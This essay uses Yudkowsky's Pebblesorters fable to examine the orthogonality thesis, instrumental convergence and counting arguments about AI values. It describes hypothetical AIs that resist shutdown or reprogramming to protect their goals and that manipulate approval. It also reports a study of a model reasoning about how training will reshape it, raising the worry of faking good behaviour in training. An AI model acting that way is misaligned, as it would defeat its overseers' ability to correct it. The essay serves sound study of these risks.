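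| Period | Links |
|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | 25 |
| 2010–2013 | 34 |
| 2014–2021 | 9 |
| 2022–February 2026 | 23 |

The fable began in a series on metaethics, but the subject of the discussions that link to it has also changed, shifting towards AI. After Yudkowsky's own run of posts ended in January 2009, the links up to 2021 came mostly from discussions of morality, decision theory and Less Wrong itself. Only one of those titles is about an AI (*Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, from 2013, about an imaginary machine that values only paperclips). From 2022 on, at least ten of the nineteen separate titles are about AI.

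More than half of the links are in comments, where people often seem to be recommending the fable. Four are in threads welcoming newcomers to Less Wrong, and two are in a discussion of what an FAQ should contain.

The post with the most votes that links to the story is *A central AI alignment problem*, from June 2022, by Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares predicts that an AI will at some point become able to master fields far beyond its training, and that whatever made it behave well in training will not carry over. He imagines a company that teaches an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. The company concludes that alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, was easy. Then the AI's abilities grow suddenly, and it starts to resist being shut down, because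 staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

At this point Soares mentions "the pebble sorters on the wrong side of the Great War of 1957". Their error could not last once arithmetic developed, and he expects better reasoning to "steamroll" the company's safety training in the same way. He uses only the war from the fable. In the story, better arithmetic puts an end to heaps of 1957, which is good news, but in his comparison better reasoning removes a safeguard people wanted to keep.

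At'gra'len'ley's two heaps ended the war only because both countries already wanted correct heaps. Better reasoning would defeat a safeguard in the same way only if the safeguard blocked something the AI already wanted. Soares thinks it would. He describes the AI's goal as a "free parameter", meaning that greater ability does not move it toward what its makers prefer. This view is close to the orthogonality thesis, and closer to the fable's heaps of 8 than to the war he cites.

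Bensinger (2023) wrote *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard source that laid out the case for AI catastrophe as premises and a conclusion. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In the part closest to the fable, "Values Aren't Shared By Default", Bensinger claims that if nobody tries to align the first AIs able to do science at a human level, those AIs will almost certainly not share human values. For support he lists essays that argue the point directly, including one on orthogonality and one claiming that for any argument, however persuasive, someone could in principle build a mind that responds to it differently. The fable would be a poor substitute for these essays because Yudkowsky made the Pebblesorters up. They make the premise easier to picture, but they are not evidence about which minds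 people will actually build.

In metaethics the fable is used more modestly, as an example of a community with a definite standard that outsiders can follow without caring about it. This use suits people who reject moral realism. Lukas Gloor links to the fable in *The Life-Goals Framework* (2022), subtitled *How I Reason About Morality as an Anti-Realist*. People also linked to it in 2011 and 2013, in threads about what Yudkowsky's own theory of morality was and why so few people had apparently understood it.

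Critics of the ideas behind the fable also link to it. *A Semiotic Critique of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2024) does so, as does *The Convergent Path to the Stars* (2025), which claims in its subtitle that different civilizations would have similar values. To these critics, the story is a short, well-known version of the view they oppose. A reader's comment under *The Superwisdom Thesis* (2025), subtitled *Why Superintelligence Does Not Pose An Existential Threat*, also links to the fable, presumably as a rebuttal.

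The critiques have received low scores from readers. The semiotic critique has 3 points, and *The Convergent Path to the Stars* has 6 on Less Wrong and 8 on the other forum, while Soares's post has 281 on Less Wrong alone. But Yudkowsky founded Less Wrong, and many of its readers learned to think about AI from his essays, so these scores are poor evidence about who is right.

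## Can a mind be highly intelligent and still want the wrong heaps?

Most Pebblesorters think a highly intelligent mind could not want the wrong heaps. They expect that Biko's imagined AI, built to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, would see that 91 is incorrect and rewrite its own goal. They are right that the AI would see that 91 is incorrect.

### Biko's AI

Suppose the machine has been improving itself for some time and has 91 million pebbles to work with. It knows that 91 is 7 × 13, and it may well have noticed that the Pebblesorters favor prime heaps, which they don't know themselves. It considers switching its goal to making heaps of 101. As with every other decision, it predicts what would follow from each choice and scores the results with its utility function, which counts heaps of 91.

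If the machine keeps its goal, it will make a million heaps of 91. If it switches, it will make 900,990 heaps of 101 and no heaps of 91. It scores each choice by the number of heaps of 91, so it keeps its goal. It would do so even if this carried a one in ten chance that angry Pebblesorters would destroy it before it started, because the expected score would still be 900,000.

A Pebblesorter comparing the same two futures would score them zero and 900,990, and would urge the machine to switch. The two could agree on every fact, including that 91 is 7 times 13. The machine ignores that fact when it scores the futures because Biko told it to make heaps of 91 and didn't mention correctness.

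Greater intelligence makes the machine less likely to switch goals, because it would foresee what its later self would do with the pebbles, while a dim machine might not. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, calls the general tendency to preserve one's goals "goal-content integrity" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals (his term for terminal values) if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them, including changes by other people. When the Bikonians lost power and educated opinion turned against 91, Biko's machine would have had a reason to stop the new generation from reprogramming it.

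The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the machine judges the rewrite by its current goal, which is to make heaps of 91. The majority assume that it would use their standard instead, as a machine built to make correct heaps might. If Biko had given it that goal, and it had somehow learned what Pebblesorters mean by "correct", making heaps of 91 would have been only a subgoal, its first guess at how to make correct heaps, and it would have dropped that subgoal when it found the factors. Bostrom restricts his argument to final goals because intelligent agents revise their subgoals all the time.

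The argument also assumes that a single goal governs the machine's behavior, that the machine can predict the effects of editing itself, and that it doesn't accidentally damage the goal while making itself smarter. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, points out that Bostrom's defense relies on final goals that stay stable and override everything else, and that he assumes only that a superintelligence could have such goals. Biko's AI has such a goal because the Pebblesorters stipulate that it does.

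Even this machine might rewrite its goal in special circumstances. Bostrom mentions an agent whose partners can inspect its goals and will deal with it only if it values keeping promises for their own sake. He also mentions an agent with a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives a more violent example. A powerful AI kidnaps a weaker one that wants only paperclips and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the captive agrees, the kidnapper will maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. If it refuses, the kidnapper will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. The captive calculates that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it agrees. The Pebblesorters could make Biko's AI a similar offer by promising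 to keep a thousand heaps of 91 in a museum, if they could credibly threaten to destroy everything otherwise. The machine would agree to stop wanting heaps of 91 because a thousand of them is more than none. The discovery that 91 is 7 × 13 would play no part in its decision.

The Heap Relativists' bombs would achieve less than this, because they threaten the machine without changing its goals. An AI that favored heaps of 8 would build heaps of 7 while the bombs were attached, because it couldn't build any heaps of 8 if it were destroyed. It would also have a strong reason to get rid of the bombs.

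### Knowing which heaps are correct

In the comments under *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, one reader asked whether Unknown would now devote a lifetime to sorting pebbles, and how the Pebblesorters could be sure they wouldn't get an AI like Unknown. Another reader put the point more directly: "Nobody's arguing that a superintelligent AI won't know what we want." This reader added that the problem is that it might not care.

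Unknown understood the Pebblesorters' standard better than any Pebblesorter and could have settled the dispute over 1957 with a pocket calculator, but this understanding gave Unknown no wish to build heaps. That combination is not unusual. An anthropologist can learn which foods a religion forbids, predict its rulings on new foods, and still eat the forbidden ones.

So the majority are wrong to find it absurd that a mind could be far better than theirs at arithmetic and still not care about correct heaps. Every reader who has noticed the primes has a mind like that. Readers are weaker evidence about morality, because someone may hold that pebbles never gave anyone a reason to do anything, whereas suffering does. (Whether a mind that ignores such a reason is unreasonable is a later question.)

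David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, the machine could believe everything true about heaps and still want only 91s. Bostrom points out that his own case doesn't depend on Hume. Even if fully understanding that 91 is incorrect gave any mind some motivation to make other heaps, a strong enough desire for heaps of 91 could outweigh it. A mind could also be superb at planning and never form the belief that provides this motivation. Or engineers might build a planner so alien that it had nothing much like beliefs or desires.

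Knowing which heaps are correct is different from caring about building them, and this distinction makes it easier to see what each side in the story gets right. The majority are right that heaps of 8 and 91 are incorrect, but they are wrong to feel safe about AI. The Heap Relativists have good reason to be afraid, although they are mistaken in thinking that 91 is rejected only because of fashion. Their warning doesn't depend on their relativism, since even the most devout believer in correct heaps could have given it.

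The majority also reassures itself that a mind stupid enough to favor heaps of 8 would be too stupid to be a threat. This treats an odd goal as a sign of poor ability. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will often want the same things along the way, such as staying in existence, becoming smarter and acquiring resources. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. An AI that wanted as many heaps of 8 as possible would need quarries, energy and freedom from interference, just like one that wanted heaps of 7. Even an AI with a limited goal might keep acquiring resources after reaching it. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips makes them, then gathers more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32.

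### How strong is the general claim?

Bostrom introduced the name "orthogonality thesis" in the same paper. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and deliberately leaves out anything like wisdom. He illustrates the difference with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and says only that the man could still be intelligent in this sense.

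Bostrom allows for a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, one of Bostrom's Oxford colleagues, defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) but goes further than Bostrom and says that "taken literally" it is false. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult. Neither exclusion covers the goal of making heaps of 91 pebbles.

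*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people switch between claims of very different strength. The name contributes to this because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In one small poll by the essay's author, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship. In another poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. The essay also says that Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" could be read either way.

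| Version | What it claims | What it would mean for heaps of 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Any level of intelligence can go with any final goal | False in general, though heaps of 91 are not a counterexample |
| Armstrong's restricted version | Highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal that is not too complex and does not refer to their own intelligence | A brilliant maker of heaps of 91 could exist |
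| Armstrong's weaker version | High intelligence rules out very few such goals | Some goals may be out of reach, but probably not this one |
| Independence | An agent's intelligence gives no information about its goals | A genius is as likely as a fool to want heaps of 91 |

The fable depends only on the restricted version, because one possible example is enough to refute the majority's view. The story describes only a possible machine, so it can't settle how often real AIs would turn out like that.

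As Armstrong says, the thesis is trivially true for expected utility maximizers. Biko could have typed 101 instead of 91 and left the rest of the program alone, and the machine would have predicted and planned just as well. That makes Biko's AI the easiest case. Most of Armstrong's paper concerns harder cases, such as people and neural networks, whose goals aren't stored separately as a number that a programmer could change.

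Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis by asking what someone who denies it has to believe. If no efficient mind could have the goal of making heaps of 91, then a rich human society with an overwhelming motive to make them could not organize itself to do it. That is very hard to believe, given what people already do for money or under threat. One might object that the workers' final goal would be their wages, and that heaps would only be a means to them. Armstrong answers by imagining the workers and the paymaster inside a single machine. The machine as a whole would pursue heaps, whatever the people inside it wanted.

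I find his argument from oracles harder to resist.

An oracle, in his sense, is a superintelligent AI that only answers questions. Suppose a modest AI wants heaps of 91 and, before every move, asks an oracle which action would lead to the most of them. Together they amount to a superintelligent maker of heaps of 91. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why the oracle would lose its ability to predict when the AI asking had the wrong goal. The argument doesn't show which machines people will build, but it makes the majority's confidence look misplaced.

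### Would it question its goal?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think this line of argument depends on a narrow idea of intelligence. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they examine the case for AI catastrophe as an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine needs general intelligence, of the human kind, to escape control, but the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal.

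They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It is harmless as long as it thinks only about the board. To become dangerous, it has to realize, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But they argue that a machine that can think about banks and bribes should also be able to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They write that a line between these two kinds of thought "seems to be arbitrary."

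The same challenge applies to Biko's AI. It would be no threat if it could only arrange pebbles. But an AI that foresees a hostile generation of programmers can already reason about its wider situation, so it could presumably also question whether heaps of 91 are worth making.

Häggström says a superintelligent machine could question its goal, and might do so from time to time, depending on its design. But it would need a criterion for comparing goals, and the only one it has is its present goal. By that criterion, keeping the goal is nearly always best. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and adopt a worthier goal than making paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never really have had paperclips as its final goal, because it would have wanted them only until it found something worthier.

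He also denies that the line between the Go player's thoughts is arbitrary. Greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach because they are false. A very smart machine is less likely than a child to conclude that the moon is green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer victories at Go, the machine will reject the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, because it is false. If the phrase means more suffering than pleasure in the world, the machine can see that the thought is true and still not be moved by it, much as the primes did not move Unknown.

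Müller and Cannon are surely right that people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, but their own examples fit Häggström's account rather well. An adult playing chess with a small child realizes that winning isn't the point, and lets the child win. A general gives up a battle in order to win the war. In both cases, the person gives up one goal for something they already wanted more. Biko's AI has no other goal to turn to. Müller and Cannon add that someone who had grown up with the sole aim of counting grains of sand could still reflect on that aim and give it up. That seems likely, but such a person would also get hungry and lonely and become fond of people. People may be able to change their goals more because they have many values than because they are clever.

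Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors assumes a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. He thinks the answer would fail if three things were true together: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, but he doesn't rule it out. Most Pebblesorters believe all three about heaps. The first is true of primes, at least in the sense that 91 isn't prime whatever anyone thinks, and the second is plausible. The third is false, since readers can know what a prime is without being moved to sort pebbles.

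### Boredom and changing values

One commenter on the fable raised a different doubt, about whether a mind could care about one thing forever. The commenter argued that the capacity for boredom comes with creativity, so a superintelligence, which must be creative, would probably get bored and come to value variety. The commenter found it hard to imagine a being as conscious as a human repeating an action indefinitely without finding it less rewarding, and also expected intelligent minds to enjoy difficult tasks and complicated things. On this view, programmers should make sure a superintelligence stays conscious and can worry less about making it friendly.

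Boredom is useful to people because it stops them from wasting time on a method that has stopped producing results. A machine could get the same benefit by estimating how much another attempt is likely to add, and moving on when that is very little. It would then be highly inventive, endlessly trying new ways to quarry, transport and guard pebbles, but only to make more heaps of 91. Creativity seems to require varied methods, but the commenter gives no reason why it should also require varied goals. The commenter also concedes that a machine might make itself unconscious while modifying itself, and admits to having no idea what the machine would value then.

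The Pebblesorters are an easier case than Biko's AI, because their work changes. Every generation attempts larger heaps, and nobody knows in advance which are correct. A Pebblesorter might find this as absorbing as a mathematician finds mathematics.

Another commenter joked that if the Pebblesorters ever met an alien predator, the likely result would be many heaps of size zero. The joke reflects a reasonable doubt that evolution could produce such a species, since animals that cared only about pebbles ought to lose out to animals that cared about food and offspring. In Yudkowsky's fable, the Pebblesorters get around this by eating and mating so that they can sort pebbles. But it is doubtful that a long chain of reasoning could feed and raise a species as reliably as hunger and affection do, particularly in its early days, when its members were presumably not much brighter than Pebpanzees.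 The doubt doesn't apply to a machine, because its makers can supply it with electricity whatever its goals are.

*Are (sentient) pebblesorters possible?*, a question from February 2026, starts from the idea that wanting comes before goodness. A knife is good to someone who wants a knife and bad to someone who wants a cup. On this view, a good life is the life people want, and they don't want it because somebody prescribed it. It concludes that the only fixed foundation is valuing itself, and that every particular value can shift. It then asks whether a sentient being could have a fixed terminal value other than valuing, and if so, what would make it good.

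If valuing can stay fixed while everything else changes, then fixed terminal values are possible, and the author needs to explain why heaps could not be one. Asking what would make heaps good also seems to conflict with the author's own starting point, because if a knife is good to whoever wants one, a correct heap is good to a Pebblesorter in the same way.

The question does describe human life fairly well. Bostrom notes that people often seem content to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake, and so choose to acquire a new terminal value. A pure maximizer of heaps would make such a choice only if it led to more heaps. Human experience is therefore a reason to doubt that a mind like ours could be a Pebblesorter for life, but a much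 weaker reason to doubt that any mind could. Biko's AI also wouldn't need to be sentient to be dangerous, since an unconscious machine could use up the pebbles just as well.

### A model that considered its own training

Developers shape the behavior of present-day AI models through training, which makes some kinds of output more likely and others less, rather than by writing a line of code that reads "heaps of 91". A model might still reason about what training will do to it. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, described such a case in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reading transcripts from routine tests of the language model GLM-5.3, they noticed that it occasionally considered how its actions might influence later training. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make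 similar actions more likely later, or it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. The researchers had not tried to elicit this, and the test scenarios did not mention training.

They call this "update-aware reasoning". It resembles the step where Biko's AI predicts what its later self would do with a different goal. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training doesn't change those goals, and then pursue them afterward.

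The transcripts don't show that GLM-5.3 has a stable final goal, let alone one as alien as heaps of 91. The model reasoned this way occasionally, and it seemed to think the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman suspect the habit grew out of attempts to earn reward during training, which would make it a product of training rather than a defense against it. OpenAI has described similar reasoning in one of its internal models, which sometimes considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

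## Does the story show that an AI's values would probably be alien?

A highly intelligent machine could want heaps of 91, as Biko's imaginary AI does. It is a further claim that a machine built by real engineers probably would want something just as strange, though the fable can easily leave a reader believing it. One coherent example is enough to show that something can happen, but not how likely it is, just as a single black swan shows that swans can be black but not how many are.

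A fable is weaker evidence than a real example because its author chooses what happens in it. Another writer could have the Pebblesorters' machine work out the primes, come to value prime heaps and cover the planet with heaps of 101 pebbles. That story would be just as coherent and would show that a machine could share its makers' values, but readers wouldn't take it as a forecast. Showing that an AI's values would probably be alien, and not just that they could be, requires some knowledge of how minds come about and how often that process produces one kind of mind rather than another.

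In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, the Pebblesorters throw algorithms together at random. Nothing in that process favors primes, so the first intelligent program would be very unlikely to value them. The forecast that an AI's values would probably be alien is therefore reasonable for the Pebblesorters. Whether it is reasonable for human engineers depends on how much their methods resemble the Pebblesorters'.

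### From heaps to nests

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retold the story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Chapter 5, "Its Favorite Things", opens with intelligent aliens who care a great deal about the exact number of stones in their nests. The correct numbers are again primes. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that at least one reader will bring forty-one stones into the house just to prove a point about how varied human values are.

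Unlike the fable, the parable comes with a stated moral. The book says that most alien species, even if they evolved much as life on Earth did and could arrange things exactly as they liked, would not choose to have a large prime number of stones in every home, because there are too many other things to want. According to the book, this is as safe a prediction as saying that your next lottery ticket won't win. It then makes the same kind of prediction about AI, that most powerful AIs, if built by anything resembling current methods, would not choose a future full of happy, free people.

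The argument is that a mind could have any of an enormous number of preferences, and only a tiny fraction of them would lead it to build a future that humans would like, so a powerful AI's preferences will very probably fall outside that fraction. Much of the rest of the chapter's case depends on this conclusion. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, also on the book's website, the chapter's two central points are that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little.

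The prediction about aliens is convincing mainly because nobody knows of anything that would push an unrelated species toward prime numbers of stones. Suppose astronomers found a species that the nest aliens had raised from the egg, taught from nest-alien books, and praised or scolded over every nest. Most people would be less confident that this species didn't care about having a prime number of stones in its nests. An AI that learns from human writing and human ratings is in some ways more like this species than like an unrelated one.

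### Counting needs a weighting

A lottery ticket will probably lose because there are many losing tickets and each ticket is equally likely to win. If the organizers rigged the draw for one ticket, that ticket would win however many others there were.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from a seminar on superintelligence, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The puzzle starts with an equal-sided triangle inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. If you draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

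- Choose both ends at random, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The chord is longer if its other end falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
- Choose a random point along a random radius, and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
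- Choose a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer if the point lies within a smaller circle, half as wide, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

All three calculations are correct because the question doesn't specify how the chord is drawn. Similarly, we can't derive a probability from "most possible goals are bad for us" without specifying how an AI gets its goals.

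One reader of the essay argued that this objection changed little, because almost any reasonable probability distribution over possible minds gives friendly ones a tiny share unless somebody builds a lot of very specific information into it. The essay's author replied with an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as smart as a mouse, presumably only a vanishingly small fraction would also produce legs, since most would produce blobs of brain, yet evolution produces legs without much trouble.

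The reader's own rough figures support the same point. The odds are astronomically bad for a random network, rise to perhaps 20 percent after training on existing data, and reach perhaps 50 percent after further training. The reader made up these numbers for illustration, but if the odds change this way, they depend almost entirely on the details of training, and the original count of possible minds hardly matters.

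In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger SE Gyges compares the book's reasoning with a common creationist argument. Creationists say that working proteins are so rare among possible ones that evolution could never have found them. But evolution keeps what works and changes it slightly, rather than picking each protein at random. For example, the proteins that let people see red and green are about 96 percent alike. AI developers also start from what they have, which is mostly human data and earlier AI systems. Gyges accepts that something very smart could want almost anything, but objects to the book's claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however people train it.

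Gyges goes too far in saying that Yudkowsky and Soares have no other grounds for their forecast. They also argue that training selects for behavior and that many different motives produce the same behavior, so they don't need to claim that an AI is drawn at random. On a page of the book's website about how training can miss its target, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may care about red barns, or it may instead like bright colors, smooth arm movements or its owner's approving looks. Any of these motives would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different results if the AI became far more intelligent and had more than a barn to work with.

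The authors' favorite evidence for this comes from evolution. A squirrel hoards nuts without any plan for surviving the winter and having offspring. Humans understand reproduction perfectly well, but they line up for new video games and not for the chance to donate sperm or eggs. In an online poll, the authors asked people whether they would pay one dollar to have a million children born next year with one of their chromosomes each. Genetically, that is like having tens of thousands of children. More than 1,500 people answered, and about 49 percent said no. (The authors advise against taking the poll too seriously, not least because the offer came from "a shady superbeing".)

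But evolution may be a poor guide to AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little of the information in a brain and nothing learned during life. AI developers use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the numbers in a network to improve its output. The three authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think this is closer than natural selection to how a person learns. For example, someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too.

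That is a serious objection to the analogy, but Yudkowsky and Soares have a better example that doesn't depend on squirrels. People rate an AI's answers during training, and both "do what is helpful" and "do what makes people say you are being helpful" fit those ratings. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* says that current AIs are in practice learning the second, and cites chatbots that flattered users into psychosis.

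### What 120 heaps can teach

Pebbles make it easy to see how training can leave a machine's goal undetermined. Suppose the Pebblesorters give up on random algorithms and train a machine on their verdicts instead. They show it every heap size from 1 to 120 and accurately label the thirty that are correct. The machine learns to agree with them on all 120 heaps, and the Pebblesorters celebrate.

The machine may have learned that correct heaps are prime, or it may have learned a shortcut, which is to accept 2, 3, 5, 7 and any other heap above 1 that isn't a multiple of one of them. The two rules agree on every heap up to 120. The square root of 120 is just under 11, so every incorrect heap in the lessons, apart from the single pebble, is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The rules first disagree at 121, which the shortcut accepts even though it is 11 × 11.

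| Heap | "Prime" | The shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 91 = 7 × 13 | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 113 | Correct | Correct |
| 120 = 2 × 60 | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 121 = 11 × 11 | Incorrect | Correct |
| 143 = 11 × 13 | Incorrect | Correct |
| 1957 = 19 × 103 | Incorrect | Correct |

A machine that had learned the shortcut would reject Biko's heaps and pass every test the Pebblesorters thought to give it. But it would also approve heaps of 1957 pebbles, a size they once fought a nuclear war over. Among heaps of up to 1000 pebbles, it would misjudge only 63 sizes, all larger than any it was trained on.

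Adding 121 to the lessons would rule out this shortcut, but not a slightly longer one that also rejects larger multiples of 11. That rule works until 169, which is 13 × 13. Some wrong rule will fit all the heaps in the lessons, however many the Pebblesorters use.

But this shows only what could happen, and counting the possibilities is a bad way to judge how likely it is. Each of the 880 heap sizes from 121 to 1000 could be judged correct or incorrect, so there are about 10<sup>265</sup> ways to continue the verdicts, and only one gets every heap right. If all of them were equally likely, a student would have almost no chance of learning the primes from examples, yet a bright child can often do it from fewer than 120.

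Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, show that the same reasoning fails for real neural networks. They wrote more than a year before the book came out and were criticizing a related argument, that AIs would probably behave well in training while hiding other goals. In one experiment they cite, Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 of the 100 million problems that add two numbers of up to four digits. The number of ways to answer all 100 million problems while getting those 992 right is more than 430 million digits long, and almost all of these ways get most of the other problems wrong. Yet networks trained like this do well on problems they have never seen.

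Tom Goldstein and colleagues also showed that the bad solutions exist, by deliberately producing some. They rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside their training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Many of them lay close to the networks that ordinary training finds. In one demonstration, ordinary training passed through a region full of solutions that scored below 53 percent on new cases, where guessing would score 50, and ended at one that scored 98.5.

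So training is far from a random choice of rule. One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay replied that researchers had worked hard to find techniques that avoid this kind of failure, and that nobody yet has such techniques for giving an AI the right goals. The experiments also test networks on problems broadly similar to the ones they were trained on. Belrose and Pope cite other work in which success in training predicted success on test cases that looked fairly different, but a mind that gains new abilities faces a larger change. Even the machine with the shortcut would be right about roughly 93 percent of the heaps from 121 to 1000, so a good score on somewhat larger heaps would not show that it had learned the primes.

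In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right, and it kept going right when the researchers moved the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds was enough to fix the problem. Many strange rules would still have fitted those rounds, but the AI learned to go for the coin.

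The Pebblesorters could do something similar by mixing a few larger heaps into the lessons, but only if they knew which large heaps were correct. They don't, and large heaps are the hardest for them to check. It is also unclear which rule would be easier for the machine. "Prime" is shorter to state, but the shortcut never takes more than four divisions. A learner that favors short descriptions and one that favors quick calculations might learn different rules from the same 120 lessons.

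Belrose and Pope would add that it may be a mistake to ask which rule is the machine's "real" goal. They expect that trained networks, unlike Biko's AI, generally won't store a goal in one place. They discuss an old puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. In their view there is no precise answer, because goals are just a way to describe patterns of behavior, and training only has to produce the right behavior in the situations the system is likely to meet. This is sensible for a system that meets a limited range of situations, but a superintelligence is likely to meet many that its makers never tried, and to create some of them itself. A machine that accepts heaps of 121 will build them, whether or not anyone thinks it had a goal beforehand.

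### Knowing the rule and wanting it

Even if the lessons go perfectly and the machine learns that correct heaps have a prime number of pebbles, it might use the rule only to predict what its teachers will say, as any reader of the fable could.

Mistaken teachers make this worse. If Biko's followers had trained the machine, they would have marked heaps of 91 as correct. A machine that cared about primes would have lost marks for refusing to build them, while one that cared only about approval would have built them and scored perfectly. Training would then have favored seeking approval over caring about correctness, though nobody intended it to. When the Bikonians fell from power, the approval-seeking machine would have scattered its heaps of 91 along with everyone else and appeared to have learned from a mistake.

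The Pebblesorters might be content with an AI that seeks approval, since it would go along with their judgment of every heap. But it would go along only while pleasing them was the easiest way to get approval. With enough power, it might find it easier to frighten them into approving, or to replace them with creatures that approve of everything. No one can tell from its good behavior among weak and honest teachers whether it would do either.

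### Human text and human ratings

The makers of today's language models (programs such as ChatGPT that write replies to users) understand their methods much better than the Pebblesorters understand theirs. They also build far more of their own ways of thinking into the machine.

| | The Pebblesorters' project | A present-day language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Algorithms thrown together at random | A network that learns to predict billions of human texts |
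| What the makers select for | Any kind of intelligence | Accurate predictions, then answers that people rate highly |
| How the makers' values get in | By luck, if at all | Through the texts and the ratings |

Quintin Pope had already argued along these lines in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He expects trained AIs to occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, near humans, partly because they learn from what humans have written. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that learning from human data makes an AI more likely to care about what humans care about, but say "this doesn't help much." They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which improves the odds enormously but leaves them hopeless.

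The comparison assumes what they need to show. What monkeys type doesn't depend on what anyone hopes to get from them, but a language model learns from texts that contain the values in question. Given the first half of *Hamlet* and a lot of practice, a language model would do much better than the monkeys. Their stronger point is that a model can learn everything people mean by "kindness" without being motivated by kindness, just as it can know the rule without wanting to follow it.

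In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen of the Free University of Brussels denies that intelligence and goals can be separated so easily. He starts from the fact that living things must keep themselves going or die. An animal that spits out a bitter berry has judged it bad before the poison could kill it. Evolution built up many such judgments, and perception and reasoning developed alongside them to pick out whatever mattered for survival. An animal doesn't first form a neutral description of the world and then work out what it wants.

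Heylighen thinks any real intelligence has to work roughly like this. A mind that examined every possible consequence before acting would never finish. Even a 500-word reply, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, could be written in 10<sup>2000</sup> ways. Values make the task manageable by directing attention to what is relevant. On his account, language models learn this sense of relevance, and human values with it, from human text, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. If someone asks a model to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, it won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

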